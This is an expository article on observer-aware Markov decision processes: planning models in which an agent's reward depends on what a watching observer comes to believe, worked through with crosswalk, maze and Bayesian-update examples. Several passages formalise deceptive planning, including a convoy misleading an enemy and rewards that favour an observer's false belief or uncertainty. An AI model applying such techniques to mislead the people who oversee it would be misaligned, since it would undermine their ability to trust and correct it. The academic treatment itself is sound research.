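# Observer-Aware Markov Decision Processes

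## Acting while an observer draws conclusions about you

An observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step while someone watches, and whose reward depends on what the watcher comes to believe about it. It belongs to automated planning, the branch of AI that works out courses of action in advance. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) introduced the model in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, using a road traffic example.

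A self-driving car is going to stop at a crosswalk that a pedestrian is also approaching. The car would save time by holding its speed and braking late, but the pedestrian doesn't know its plan and sees only a fast car coming, which may well feel unsafe. If the car's planner takes the pedestrian's point of view into account, the car can brake earlier, losing a little time but letting the pedestrian see that it is going to stop. The car would have stopped in time either way, so braking early helps only by changing what the pedestrian believes as the car approaches.

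Miura and Zilberstein call this observer-aware behaviour, a term that also covers explicit signals such as a driver's hand gesture. The observer is whoever watches the agent and forms beliefs about it. The basic model leaves out the observer's reactions, although a real pedestrian would also respond to the car by hurrying or stepping back.

### States, actions and values

The model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a decision problem that unfolds over time and involves chance. An MDP has a set S of states, each of which describes the whole situation at one moment. For the crosswalk, a state might record the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position. The set A contains the actions, which here are changes of speed. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In Miura and Zilberstein's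 version of the crosswalk, the pedestrian moves forward with probability 0.9 at each time step and otherwise stands still, so even a car with perfect control of its own speed cannot be sure of the next state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

After each action the agent receives a reward, a number for how good or bad that step was. A lost second might give a small negative reward and a collision a very large negative one. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along one course of events.

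A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and gives a probability for each action there, or simply names one action. A history-dependent policy may use the whole history, that is, the sequence of states and actions so far. The value of a policy in state s is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | S₀ = s, π ]

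If the problem has a finite horizon H, the sum stops there. It is often more useful to know the value of a single action. The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected return from taking a once and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

In this example with made-up numbers, γ = 0.9 and the car can coast or brake. Coasting gives an immediate reward of −1. The pedestrian then steps forward with probability 0.9, which puts the car in a state with value −10, or stays put with probability 0.1, which puts it in a state with value 0. The Q-value of coasting is therefore −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × −10 + 0.1 × 0) = −9.1. Braking gives an immediate reward of −5 and leads to a state with value −2 whatever the pedestrian does, so its Q-value is −5 + 0.9 × −2 = −6.8, and the car should brake. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and Q* stands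 for the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally from the second step on.

In an ordinary MDP, the agent gains nothing by remembering the past, because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Some stationary policy is therefore always optimal, although with a finite horizon it must also know how many steps remain. Remembering the past can matter when the reward depends on an observer's belief. Suppose two cars are both ten metres from a crosswalk at walking pace, but one has braked gently over a long distance and the other has braked suddenly. Their states are identical, but a pedestrian who watched the first car may believe something different from one who watched the second. A reward that depends on the pedestrian's belief can therefore depend on the history. For this reason, *Beyond Markov Decision Process with Scalar Markovian Rewards* (Miura, 2022)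 treats observer-aware agents as a case that the usual kind of reward does not cover.

A penalty for driving fast near crosswalks may produce the same early braking at this crosswalk without a model of the pedestrian's mind, but it would not suit every crosswalk. Miura and Zilberstein also tried a variant in which the crosswalk is far enough from the pedestrian that the car has no need to slow down. There the clearest thing the car can do is accelerate, which a speed penalty would discourage. Miura acknowledges that one could argue for such a penalty, and gives a more abstract answer. He cites a 2021 result by Abel and colleagues that, for some sets of policies a designer might want to call good, no ordinary reward function picks out exactly that set.

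### Bayes' rule

The observer's side of the problem needs a rule for learning from what the agent does. Bayes' rule turns the probability of some evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. Here the hypotheses are the agent's possible types. A type is a fixed characteristic that the observer is unsure of, such as the agent's goal or what it is able to do, and Θ is the set of types. The observer's belief b gives each type θ a probability. After the agent makes a move, the new probability is

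Pr(θ | move) = Pr(move | θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ Pr(move | θ′) b(θ′)

The observer multiplies the old probability of each type by how likely that type was to make the move, then rescales the results to sum to one. This new belief is called the posterior.

Miura and Zilberstein supply two figures that one can put through the rule. An agent in a small maze is heading for one of two goals, A or B. At each step it can stay where it is or move in any of eight directions. According to the observer's model of the agent, an agent bound for A would choose south as its first move with probability of about 0.08, and an agent bound for B with probability of about 0.05. If the observer starts with even odds, the posterior on A after a move to the south is

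0.08 × 0.5 / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

and a second move with the same two likelihoods would raise it to about 0.72. Only the ratio of 8 to 5 matters. South is in fact a poor move for both goals: an agent that picked blindly among its nine options would go south about 0.11 of the time, more often than either purposeful agent. It is just less poor for A than for B. That is enough for an agent that wants to be understood, which can make a detour to the south and so let the observer know early that it is not going to B. The 0.11 also hints at a cost. If the observer has a third hypothesis in mind, that the agent is wandering at random, the detour strengthens that one as well.

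### Separate lines of research before 2021

By then, researchers in robotics and planning had been studying this kind of behaviour for most of a decade, and each group had its own vocabulary and method.

Legible behaviour makes the agent's true goal easy to infer, while predictable behaviour is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that the two properties are different and often conflict, though writers on robot motion had often assumed that predictable motion is automatically legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting, since people write clearly when someone else has to read the page but are not expected to do so in a diary. They also give the example of a robot hand that reaches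 for one of two objects standing close together. The direct reach is predictable, but in its early stages it fits either object. Swinging out wide, away from the wrong object, makes the goal clear early but lengthens the path.

Their method treats a motion as a continuous curve and assumes that the observer finds curves more probable when they score lower on some measure, such as length. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's probability for each goal at every point in the motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates the legibility score as the average probability of the true goal over the motion, with extra weight on the early part. The robot starts from an initial curve and gradually bends it to raise the score. Dragan and Srinivasa found that some exaggeration helps, but that too much makes people confused and less confident about what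 the robot is doing, so the method searches only curves that are not too unexpected. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) adapts this approach to assistive robots that have no goal of their own and should reveal through their motion the goal they have inferred for the user.

Explicable behaviour fits what the observer expects of the agent. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room that is too bright. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or stand in front of the window, which may use the least battery power but would puzzle almost anyone. The person set the goal and so knows it, but has an incomplete picture of the robot's abilities and costs. Ideally the robot would minimise the cost of its plan plus a weighted distance between that plan and the one the person has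 in mind. Because nobody can observe the plan in the person's mind, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a statistical model on example plans in which each action is labelled with the task it seems to serve, or left unlabelled if it makes no sense. The explicability of a new plan is the share of its actions that the model labels with a task.

Predictable behaviour makes the agent's next moves easy to guess. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues consider a robot that must visit five targets and an observer who knows the task. The shortest route begins at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other targets remains unclear. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, the observer can be fairly sure that 2, 3, 4 and 5 will follow in that order. Their planner looks for a complete plan whose first t actions make the remaining ones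 as easy as possible to infer, and it can change the later actions as well as the early ones. They distinguish predictability from legibility using the example of a household robot that picks up a knife. The robot is legible if an observer can tell that it is about to slice vegetables, and predictable if the observer can also tell in what order it will cut them.

Deceptive behaviour leads the observer to a false belief or keeps the observer from reaching a true one. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, also from 2017, Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to learn which, in order to send an assassin there. The convoy can practise simulation, by appearing to go somewhere else, or dissimulation, by leaving the enemy unsure. Every path eventually reveals the destination, because the enemy sees where it ends. Masters and Sardina therefore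 look for paths whose last deceptive point, the last place at which the true destination does not yet look the most likely, is as close to the destination as possible.

Their observer ranks destinations by how much closer the convoy has come to each since the start, measured along the best route. This observer's belief depends on the convoy's present position and not on how it got there, so a planner can compute the belief for every point on the map beforehand. The two braking cars would look the same to such an observer. How much the history matters therefore depends on the assumed observer, and different lines of research assumed different ones.

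Researchers also used the same words for different things. For Dragan and her co-authors, the most predictable motion is the most efficient one, while Fisac and colleagues will accept a less efficient plan for the sake of predictability. Zhang and colleagues remarked that what they called predictability was analogous to Dragan's legibility. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), in *Explicability?*, complained of "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics" and proposed a taxonomy. In their scheme, legibility reduces doubt about goals, whereas explicability and predictability take a goal as known and concern the plan. They used small grid worlds to show that a plan can be explicable without being predictable, and vice versa. If two routes to the goal are equally short, both are explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the agent will take until the routes diverge.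 An odd detour from which only one continuation is possible is predictable but not explicable.

By 2021 two groups were trying to put these behaviours into a single formal framework. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, attributed the lack of one to conflicting assumptions behind the measures and to the different ways researchers had represented the human's beliefs. They defined explicability, legibility and predictability as probabilities that one Bayesian observer assigns, and deliberately left open what kind of planner the agent uses. Miura and Zilberstein instead defined a common planning problem. They had begun with legibility alone, in a 2020 paper on "legible MDPs". Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, single out one lesson of that paper,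 that a planner can keep increasing legibility by doing worse at the task and almost always has to balance the two. The 2021 model also covers deception and displays of ability. It keeps the states, actions and transitions of an MDP, adds a set of types and a rule for what the observer believes after any history, and lets the reward depend on that belief. An agent that wants to be understood and an agent that wants to mislead can then face the same kind of problem and differ only in which observer beliefs are rewarded.

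## The formal definition

An OAMDP consists of eight parts:

M = ⟨S, A, T, γ, s₀, Θ, B, R⟩

The first five make up an MDP with no reward: the states, the actions, the transition function, the discount factor and the state s₀ in which the agent starts. The other three bring in the observer. Θ is the set of types, B is the belief function and R is the reward function, and the last two have the forms

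B : histories → Δ(Θ)

R : S × A × Δ(Θ) → ℝ

Here Δ(Θ) is the set of probability distributions over the types. B takes a history and returns the observer's belief. R takes a state, an action and a belief, and returns a number. Miura and Zilberstein assume that S, A and Θ are finite, but the general definition allows any B and R of these forms.

In the crosswalk problem, a state records how far the car has travelled along its path (0 to 30), its speed (0 to 4) and the pedestrian's position (0 to 10). These are all whole numbers, so there are 1,705 states. Five actions change the speed by −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2. There are two types, Aware and NotAware, because the pedestrian is unsure whether the car has noticed anyone. Both types lose 1 point per step at a speed of 2 or 3 and 5 points at any other speed, but only an aware car accounts for the 1,000-point penalty for a collision, so the pedestrian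 can expect the two types to drive differently. B uses the car's driving so far to calculate the pedestrian's belief, which is a probability for each type. R gives the car a higher reward the closer that belief is to certainty about the true type.

The value of a policy π over a horizon of H steps is the expected sum of discounted rewards, as in an MDP, except that each reward now takes in the observer's current belief:

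V^π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, B(hₜ)) | S₀ = s₀, π ], with t running from 0 to H

The history hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) includes the current state but not the agent's next action, aₜ. The reward at step t therefore depends on what the observer believed before seeing aₜ. An informative action can affect the reward through the observer's belief only from the next step on, so the agent's last action cannot affect it this way. At the start, the history is just s₀, and B(s₀) is the observer's belief before the agent acts.

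### The true type and the observer's types

The designer builds the true type θ* into R rather than listing it as one of the eight parts. For a legible agent, R might penalise the distance between the observer's belief and the belief that assigns θ* probability 1. If the designer changes the true type, the target belief in R changes but B and Θ do not, so the observer draws the same conclusions from the same behaviour.

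As a result, a deceptive agent and an honest one can have the same OAMDP. Suppose the deceptive agent is heading for A, but its reward depends only on how strongly the observer believes it is heading for B. An honest agent that is heading for B and wants to be legible has the same reward, so the same policies are optimal for both, and the deceiver has no reason to go to A. The two problems differ only if the reward also depends on reaching the agent's actual destination.

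In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, an agent bound for A finishes when it stays put at A, but an agent bound for B would not finish there. If the designer wants the real agent's journey to end at its own goal, T must depend on the true goal, as well as R.

The types are hypotheses that the designer attributes to the observer. No chance event at the start picks a type, and T does not take a type as an argument. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, compare them to the types in Bayesian games, which model players with private information. Θ can include a type that no real agent is likely to have. To produce explicable behaviour, for example, Miura and Zilberstein add a type that acts at random, so that the real agent can avoid looking like it. A type also does not strictly have to be a trait of the agent. In the version of the crosswalk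 example where the clearest signal is to accelerate, the two types, Close and Far, describe where the crosswalk is.

The observer can only form beliefs about the types in Θ. A real pedestrian who sees a car approach at speed may wonder whether its brakes have failed, but if Θ contains only Aware and NotAware, the planner cannot take that worry into account.

B is also an assumption. It is the agent's model of the observer, and it returns a single belief for any history, so the agent is never uncertain about what the observer thinks. Only experiments can show whether real pedestrians think this way, and if they don't, a policy that is optimal under B can still confuse them.

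There is also a gap between how the agent acts and how the observer expects it to act. According to *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025), the usual observer has a separate MDP in mind for each type, with its own reward and possibly its own transitions and end states, and expects an agent of that type to act roughly optimally in that MDP. The real agent is solving a different problem, because its reward depends on the observer's belief. Lepers and colleagues note that its behaviour will probably not match any type perfectly unless its reward, transitions and end states match those of some type.

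In the maze, for example, the real agent detours south only because someone is watching, and the observer has no hypothesis that covers this. To the observer, the detour is a clumsy move that an agent bound for A would make a little more often. *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes three layers: a task, an observer who expects the agent to pursue that task, and an agent that plans around the observer's expectation.

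### Weighing the task against the belief

The general reward R(s, a, b) can combine states, actions and beliefs in any way. In their 2024 paper, Miura and Zilberstein adopt a simpler form that keeps the task apart from the observer:

R(s, a, b) = λ R_task(s, a) + (1 − λ) R_belief(b), with λ between 0 and 1

When λ = 1, the observer makes no difference and the problem is an ordinary MDP. When λ = 0, only the observer's belief counts, and Miura warns that optimising for interpretability alone can lead to degenerate behaviour. In the crosswalk problem, a mild example, the car shows most clearly that it is aware of the pedestrian by braking at once and continuing to brake until it stops. Once the pedestrian is convinced, the car has no incentive to drive on, because its reward depends only on the pedestrian's belief.

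In a made-up example, λ determines which of two routes an agent takes. The direct route has a total task reward of −4 and a total belief reward of −2, because the observer stays unsure for most of the way. The detour has totals of −6 and −1. With λ = 0.5, the direct route scores −3 and the detour −3.5, so the agent takes the direct route. With λ = 0.25, the scores are −2.5 and −2.25, so the agent takes the detour. The choice changes at λ = 1/3.

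The effect of a given λ depends on the units of the two rewards. If R_belief is the negative Euclidean distance between the observer's belief and the target belief, its minimum is −√2, or about −1.41. In the crosswalk, the reward per step is 4 points lower at a bad speed than at a good one, and a collision reduces it by 1,000. With λ = 0.5, the observer's belief can change the reward on any one step by at most 0.7, while a bad speed changes it by 2. Some authors leave out the normalisation; Lepers and colleagues, for example, add the two rewards without weights in some of their experiments. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so a plain sum is equivalent to λ = 0.5.

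The split makes the reward less expressive. R_belief depends only on the belief, so unlike the original R(s, a, b), it cannot make the pedestrian's belief count while the pedestrian is at the kerb and stop counting once they are safely across.

### Why the reward depends on the history

Suppose an agent is heading for either A or B, and can reach a certain square by going up and then right, or right and then up. The observer thinks an agent heading for A is three times as likely to go up first as an agent heading for B, and half as likely to go right first. The second move of each route is equally likely for both types. If the observer starts with even odds, it gives A a probability of 0.75 after the agent goes up first, and 0.33 after it goes right first. If the reward is the probability of A, it has to differ between the two routes. But both routes lead to the same state, as with the two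 braking cars, so no function of the current state and action can return both values.

Miura and Zilberstein classify the OAMDP as a special case of the decision process with non-Markovian reward, which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove defined in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). In this older model, states change as in an MDP, but the reward can depend on the whole sequence of states so far. In one of the paper's examples, a robot gets a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand. Policies in this model therefore have to be history-dependent. The 1996 definition uses sequences of states alone, whereas an OAMDP's observer may also learn from the actions. To fit an OAMDP into the older model, each action has to be recorded in the state that follows it.

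There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can list a separate reward for each one. Bacchus and colleagues instead use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened and when, such as "there is coffee now, and someone asked for it within the last three steps". A planner can then compute from the formula how much of the history it must store. An OAMDP doesn't need such formulas, because B maps the history to a belief and R assigns a reward based on that belief.

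The usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the past to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a two-state process. A condition p is false in one state and true in the other, and the agent receives a reward only the first time p becomes true. The current state does not show whether p has been true before. Adding one bit of memory to record this turns the two states into four, only one of which carries the reward, and the result is an ordinary MDP. To be legitimate, such an expansion must offer the same actions with the same probabilities as the original and give the same rewards along every possible sequence. Any policy for the expanded MDP then translates back into a history-dependent policy of equal value for the original problem.

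When the observer is Bayesian, the observer's belief can replace that extra bit. By Bayes' rule, the new belief depends only on the old one and on the assumed likelihood P̂(s′, a | s, θ), which is the observer's probability that an agent of type θ in state s would take action a and end up in s′. In the example with the two routes, suppose the agent's next move is twice as likely for A as for B. The observer's probability for A rises from 0.75 to 0.86 if the agent went up first, and from 0.33 to 0.5 if it went right first. Given the square and the current belief, a planner can compute the new belief without knowing which route the agent took. It can also merge any two histories that end in the same square with the same belief, since the same possible futures follow from both.

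The state-belief pair (s, b) therefore has the Markov property that the state alone lacks. If U(b, s, a, s′) stands for the observer's updated belief, then, with no limit on the number of steps, the best value that the agent can achieve satisfies

V*(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′, U(b, s, a, s′)) ]

This equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary MDP, but it uses two models of the world. The agent uses T to predict what will happen and U to predict how the observer's belief will change in response. The equation holds even if the observer is mistaken about how the world works, as long as the agent knows what those mistaken ideas are. Only s′ is random, because once the agent knows the next state, it also knows the next belief.

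Planning over pairs of state and belief gives the agent less to remember, but the problem is still large. There are finitely many states but a continuum of possible beliefs. In the crosswalk, the car has five actions and the pedestrian either steps forward or stands still, so each time step can multiply the number of histories by ten, and ten time steps can produce ten billion. Planning over pairs reduces computation only where several of these histories lead to the same state and the same belief. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, reduce the number of pairs further by replacing the continuum of beliefs with a grid.

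If an observer does not follow Bayes' rule, the current belief may not be enough to predict the next one. A planner can always use the full history as its state, as Lepers and colleagues point out. Some observers' beliefs depend only on the current state. Examples are the enemy in Masters and Sardina's convoy problem and the observer in Lepers and colleagues' 2024 paper, who predicts the agent's next action from the current state. For these observers, B(s) can replace B(h), so the reward R(s, a, B(s)) depends only on the state and the action, and standard MDP methods apply.

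### Partially observable MDPs

Readers of the planning literature will probably associate beliefs with a different model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot navigating an office building. The robot's movements are unreliable, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o when action a leads to state s′. The agent sees only the observation, not the state, and keeps a belief about which state it might be in.

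Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of an agent in a row of four cells, with a goal in the third. The agent can recognise the goal cell but cannot tell the other three apart, and it is equally likely to start in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so it has most likely been at the eastern end all along. These four probabilities summarise everything in the agent's past that bears on where it is, just as the observer's belief in an OAMDP summarises everything that bears on the agent's type.

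The resemblance is a little misleading. In a POMDP, the acting agent holds a belief about the current state of the world, which changes as the agent moves, whereas in an OAMDP the observer holds a belief about a type that stays fixed. The OAMDP agent has nothing to find out, because it sees the state, its reward already reflects its true type, and it can use B to work out what the observer believes. It might still act to inform the observer, while the lost robot may need to stop and read a sign to inform itself.

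Miura and Zilberstein argue that OAMDPs are neither a special case nor a generalization of POMDPs. An OAMDP cannot represent the agent's own uncertainty about the current state, because the agent sees that state and the probability of the next state depends on it. In a POMDP, the agent's expectations about its next observation depend on its belief, and hence on its whole past.

In the other direction, the obstacle is the reward. A POMDP attaches rewards to states and actions, so an agent that is unsure of its state has an expected reward of Σₛ b(s) r(s, a), which is linear in its belief b. The reward in an OAMDP need not be linear in the observer's belief. For example, an agent that wants to keep the observer unsure which of two types it is might receive the entropy of the observer's belief as its reward. This entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the observer is sure of either type. Fixed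 rewards for each type would have to be 0 to match the certain cases, and their average at even odds would then also be 0 instead of 1.

The Euclidean distance that Miura and Zilberstein use for legibility is linear in the belief when there are two types, but not when there are three. Suppose the true type has probability ½. If a single rival type has the other ½, the belief lies 0.71 from the target, whichever rival it is. If the two rivals have ¼ each, the belief is halfway between those two cases, so a linear function would also give 0.71, but the distance is 0.61.

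Treating the type as a hidden part of the state still doesn't turn the observer's problem into a POMDP, because, as Miura and Zilberstein show, the observation probabilities don't sum to one. In this construction, each state is a pair (s, θ), each observation is a pair of the new state and the action, and the probability of an observation is the observer's assumed likelihood P̂(s′, a | s, θ). The belief update looks right. But once the agent has taken action a and arrived in s′, the only possible observation is (s′, a), so every other observation must have probability zero. The probabilities for each type therefore sum to P̂(s′, a | s, θ), which is usually much less than one.

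In the maze, ignoring the chance that the agent veers off course, the total probability of seeing anything after a move south would be only about 0.08 for A and 0.05 for B. Raising both totals to 1 would make them valid, but the move would then fit both types equally well and the observer would learn nothing. Giving the missing probability to a blank observation would not help either. Most moves south would produce a blank, and a blank is slightly more likely for B (0.95) than for A (0.92), so it would count as evidence for B, the wrong goal.

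The OAMDP does not fit the POMDP framework well because a POMDP agent chooses its own actions, so it can learn about the hidden state only from their outcomes. The observer in an OAMDP often learns mainly from the agent's choice of actions. MacNally and colleagues called a similar formulation a POMDP in 2018, although Miura and Zilberstein remark that it does not update beliefs through observations. The OAMDP is, however, a special case of the interactive POMDP, a larger model in which agents hold beliefs about one another.

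### Rewards for what the agent itself believes

Some extensions of the POMDP also let the reward depend on a belief. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, proposed the ρ-POMDP for tasks whose purpose is to find something out. One of their examples is the search for a hidden object. An agent that has looked everywhere except in one place knows where the object is without having seen it. The object has not moved, so a reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot register this success. A ρ-POMDP replaces r(s, a) with ρ(b, a), a reward for the belief itself. One option is

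ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

With four possible hiding places, this measure is 0 when all four are equally likely, 1 when the agent has narrowed them down to two, and 2 when it is certain. Araya-López and colleagues also allow ρ to combine such a measure with ordinary rewards and costs, much as λ does in an OAMDP.

The belief in a ρ-POMDP is the agent's own and concerns the state of the world, so rewards usually favour knowing more. An OAMDP can just as easily reward ignorance or error, because they are the observer's. Araya-López and colleagues concentrate on convex rewards, for which the reward at a belief halfway between two others is never higher than the average of their rewards. They prove that the value function is then convex too, which lets them adapt existing POMDP algorithms. An entropy reward for keeping an observer guessing is not convex. Neither is the legibility reward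 with three types, since the reward at the halfway belief is −0.61, which is higher than the average of −0.71 for the other two.

Araya-López and colleagues anticipate the objection that information is only ever a means to something else, so a well-posed problem should reward that instead of beliefs. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what will turn up or how to respond to it. The objection also applies to OAMDPs. A pedestrian's confidence in the car presumably matters because of what the pedestrian feels or does as a result, and the basic model includes neither. The belief reward has to stand in for both, and the designer has to decide how much to reward a given belief.

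## How the observer's belief is updated

The general definition lets B be any function from histories to beliefs, even one with no pattern to it. The belief after nine steps might then be no help in working out the belief after ten, and the planner would need a separate entry for each of the billions of histories that even the crosswalk problem can produce. Miura and Zilberstein therefore concentrate on observers who update by Bayes' rule, one move at a time:

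b′(θ) = P̂(s′, a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ P̂(s′, a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

Here b is the belief before the move and b′ is the belief after it. A table of the assumed likelihoods P̂ replaces the list of histories. For the crosswalk, the table covers 2 types, 1,705 states, 5 actions and at most 2 new positions for the pedestrian, so it holds at most 34,100 numbers, however long the drive. These numbers and a starting belief determine what the observer believes after any history.

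The restriction excludes some believable observers. The likelihood of a move depends only on the type and the current state, so the observer cannot forget how the car drove a minute ago or hold on to a first impression. Once a type's probability falls to zero, it stays at zero, because the rule multiplies the old probability. If a move has zero likelihood under every type, the updated belief is undefined, because the rule divides zero by zero.

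### From goals to likelihoods

Some older programs for recognising plans estimated the likelihoods in the table from large records of past behaviour, but a designer seldom has such records for a new setting. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) instead derive the likelihoods from the assumption that agents plan more or less rationally for their goals. They proposed this as a model of how people work out each other's goals, and it matched people's inferences well in their experiments. Miura and Zilberstein use it for B in all their examples. The calculation has three steps.

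First, the observer solves one MDP for each type. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a move north, south, east or west and √2 for a diagonal move. Staying put also has a penalty of 1, so an agent gains nothing by waiting, and the penalties stop once it reaches its goal. The solution for type θ is a set of Q-values Q*_θ(s, a), each giving the value to an agent of that type of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

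Second, the observer turns these Q-values into a noisy-rational policy, also called a softmax policy:

π̂_θ(a | s) = exp(β Q*_θ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*_θ(s, a′))

The better an action is for a type, the more probable it is, but no action has probability zero. How many times more probable one action is than another depends only on the difference between their Q-values. If the difference is 1, the better action is exp(β) times as probable, or about 2.7 times when β = 1. The parameter β is the assumed rationality. At β = 0, every action is equally probable whatever the goal, and as β grows, the policy approaches one that always picks a best action. Lepers and colleagues write β as 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature.

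The imagined agent makes mistakes at every step, yet it values each action as if it would make none afterwards, because Q* assumes optimal play from the second step on. It also does not consider that it is being watched, which is the unaware-agent assumption.

Third, the observer combines the policy with the transition probabilities that it attributes to each type, and applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ T_θ(s, a, s′) π̂_θ(a | s) b(θ)

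The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to sum to one. If the transitions are the same for all types, T_θ is a common factor, so Miura and Zilberstein drop it. The observer then learns from the agent's choice, not from its outcome. At the crosswalk, whether the pedestrian steps forward is not evidence of what the car has noticed. The transitions matter when types differ in ability. Suppose a skilled robot arm drops a block 10% of the time and a clumsy one 50% of the time. A dropped block then multiplies the odds that the arm is clumsy by five, even if both arms would have tried the same action.

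### An example with two goals

A made-up problem with two types and two actions illustrates the update. The agent's type is its goal, X or Y, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. The goals lie in opposite directions, and at each step the agent moves toward one of them. A step toward its own goal costs 1, and a step toward the other costs 2. The number of steps is fixed and the agent's position does not affect later costs, so the remaining steps have the same value V whichever way it moves.

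For an agent bound for X, the Q-value of a step toward X is therefore −1 + V, and that of a step toward Y is −2 + V. The V cancels. With β = 1, the observer expects this agent to step toward X with probability

exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.731

and an agent bound for Y to do so with probability 0.269. After one step toward X, the belief in X is 0.731 × 0.5 / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731. A second step in the same direction raises it to 0.881. The belief in X after one, two and three steps toward X depends on β as follows:

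| Steps toward X | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.9999 |

With β = 0 the observer learns nothing, because it expects both kinds of agent to move at random. Otherwise each step toward X multiplies the odds on X by exp(β), and each step toward Y divides them by the same amount. If the agent has taken n more steps toward X than toward Y, the belief in X is 1 / (1 + exp(−βn)). One step changes the belief of an observer with β = 3 as much as three steps in the same direction change that of an observer with β = 1. Each successive step toward X adds less to the belief. With β = 1, the first step adds 0.231, the second 0.150 and the third 0.072.

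Most problems are less symmetrical. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, also with β = 1, a first move south has a likelihood of 0.08 for goal A and 0.05 for goal B. Each likelihood depends on the Q-values of all the available actions for that goal, because the probability is divided among them.

The observer can distinguish between types only if they would act differently, so an efficient move may reveal little about the goal. In a maze example from the later paper by Miura and Zilberstein, there are five possible goals and the agent keeps moving north-east, which is optimal for A, C and E but not for B and D. The observer's belief in B and D shrinks, but its beliefs in A, C and E stay equal to one another, even after more moves of the same kind.

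### When the observer cannot see the action

The observer may see where the agent ends up without seeing what it tried to do. The rule then adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led there:

b′(θ) ∝ Σₐ T_θ(s, a, s′) π̂_θ(a | s) b(θ)

Miura and Zilberstein use this version for their maze, in which the agent veers left of its intended direction with probability 0.15 and right with the same probability. An agent that arrives in the square to the south may have meant to go there, or may have tried to go south-east or south-west and veered. The belief of 0.62 in A, calculated earlier from 0.08 and 0.05, applies to an observer who sees the attempted move itself.

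Hiding the agent's actions usually weakens the observer's evidence. Suppose that each step in the two-goal example goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, and that the agent's reward depends on the step it attempted. With β = 1, an agent bound for X moves nearer to X with probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 ≈ 0.685, and an agent bound for Y does so with probability 0.315. After such a move, an observer who sees only the new position assigns X a probability of 0.685, whereas one who saw the agent attempt a step towards X would assign it 0.731.

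### Other belief functions

Motion planners often compare whole paths rather than single actions. In Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, the observer asks how wasteful the path so far would be for each goal. It adds the cost of that path to the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and compares the total with the cheapest path from the start. A goal becomes exponentially less probable as the waste grows. The cost already spent is the same for every goal and cancels, which leaves

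b(G) ∝ exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now)) × prior(G)

where V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from the given point. If A and B both cost 10 to reach from the start, and now cost 6 and 8, the odds on A are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. They would be the same if the robot had looped the loop on the way. Like the enemy watching the convoy in Masters and Sardina's problem, this observer needs to know only where the agent started and where it is now.

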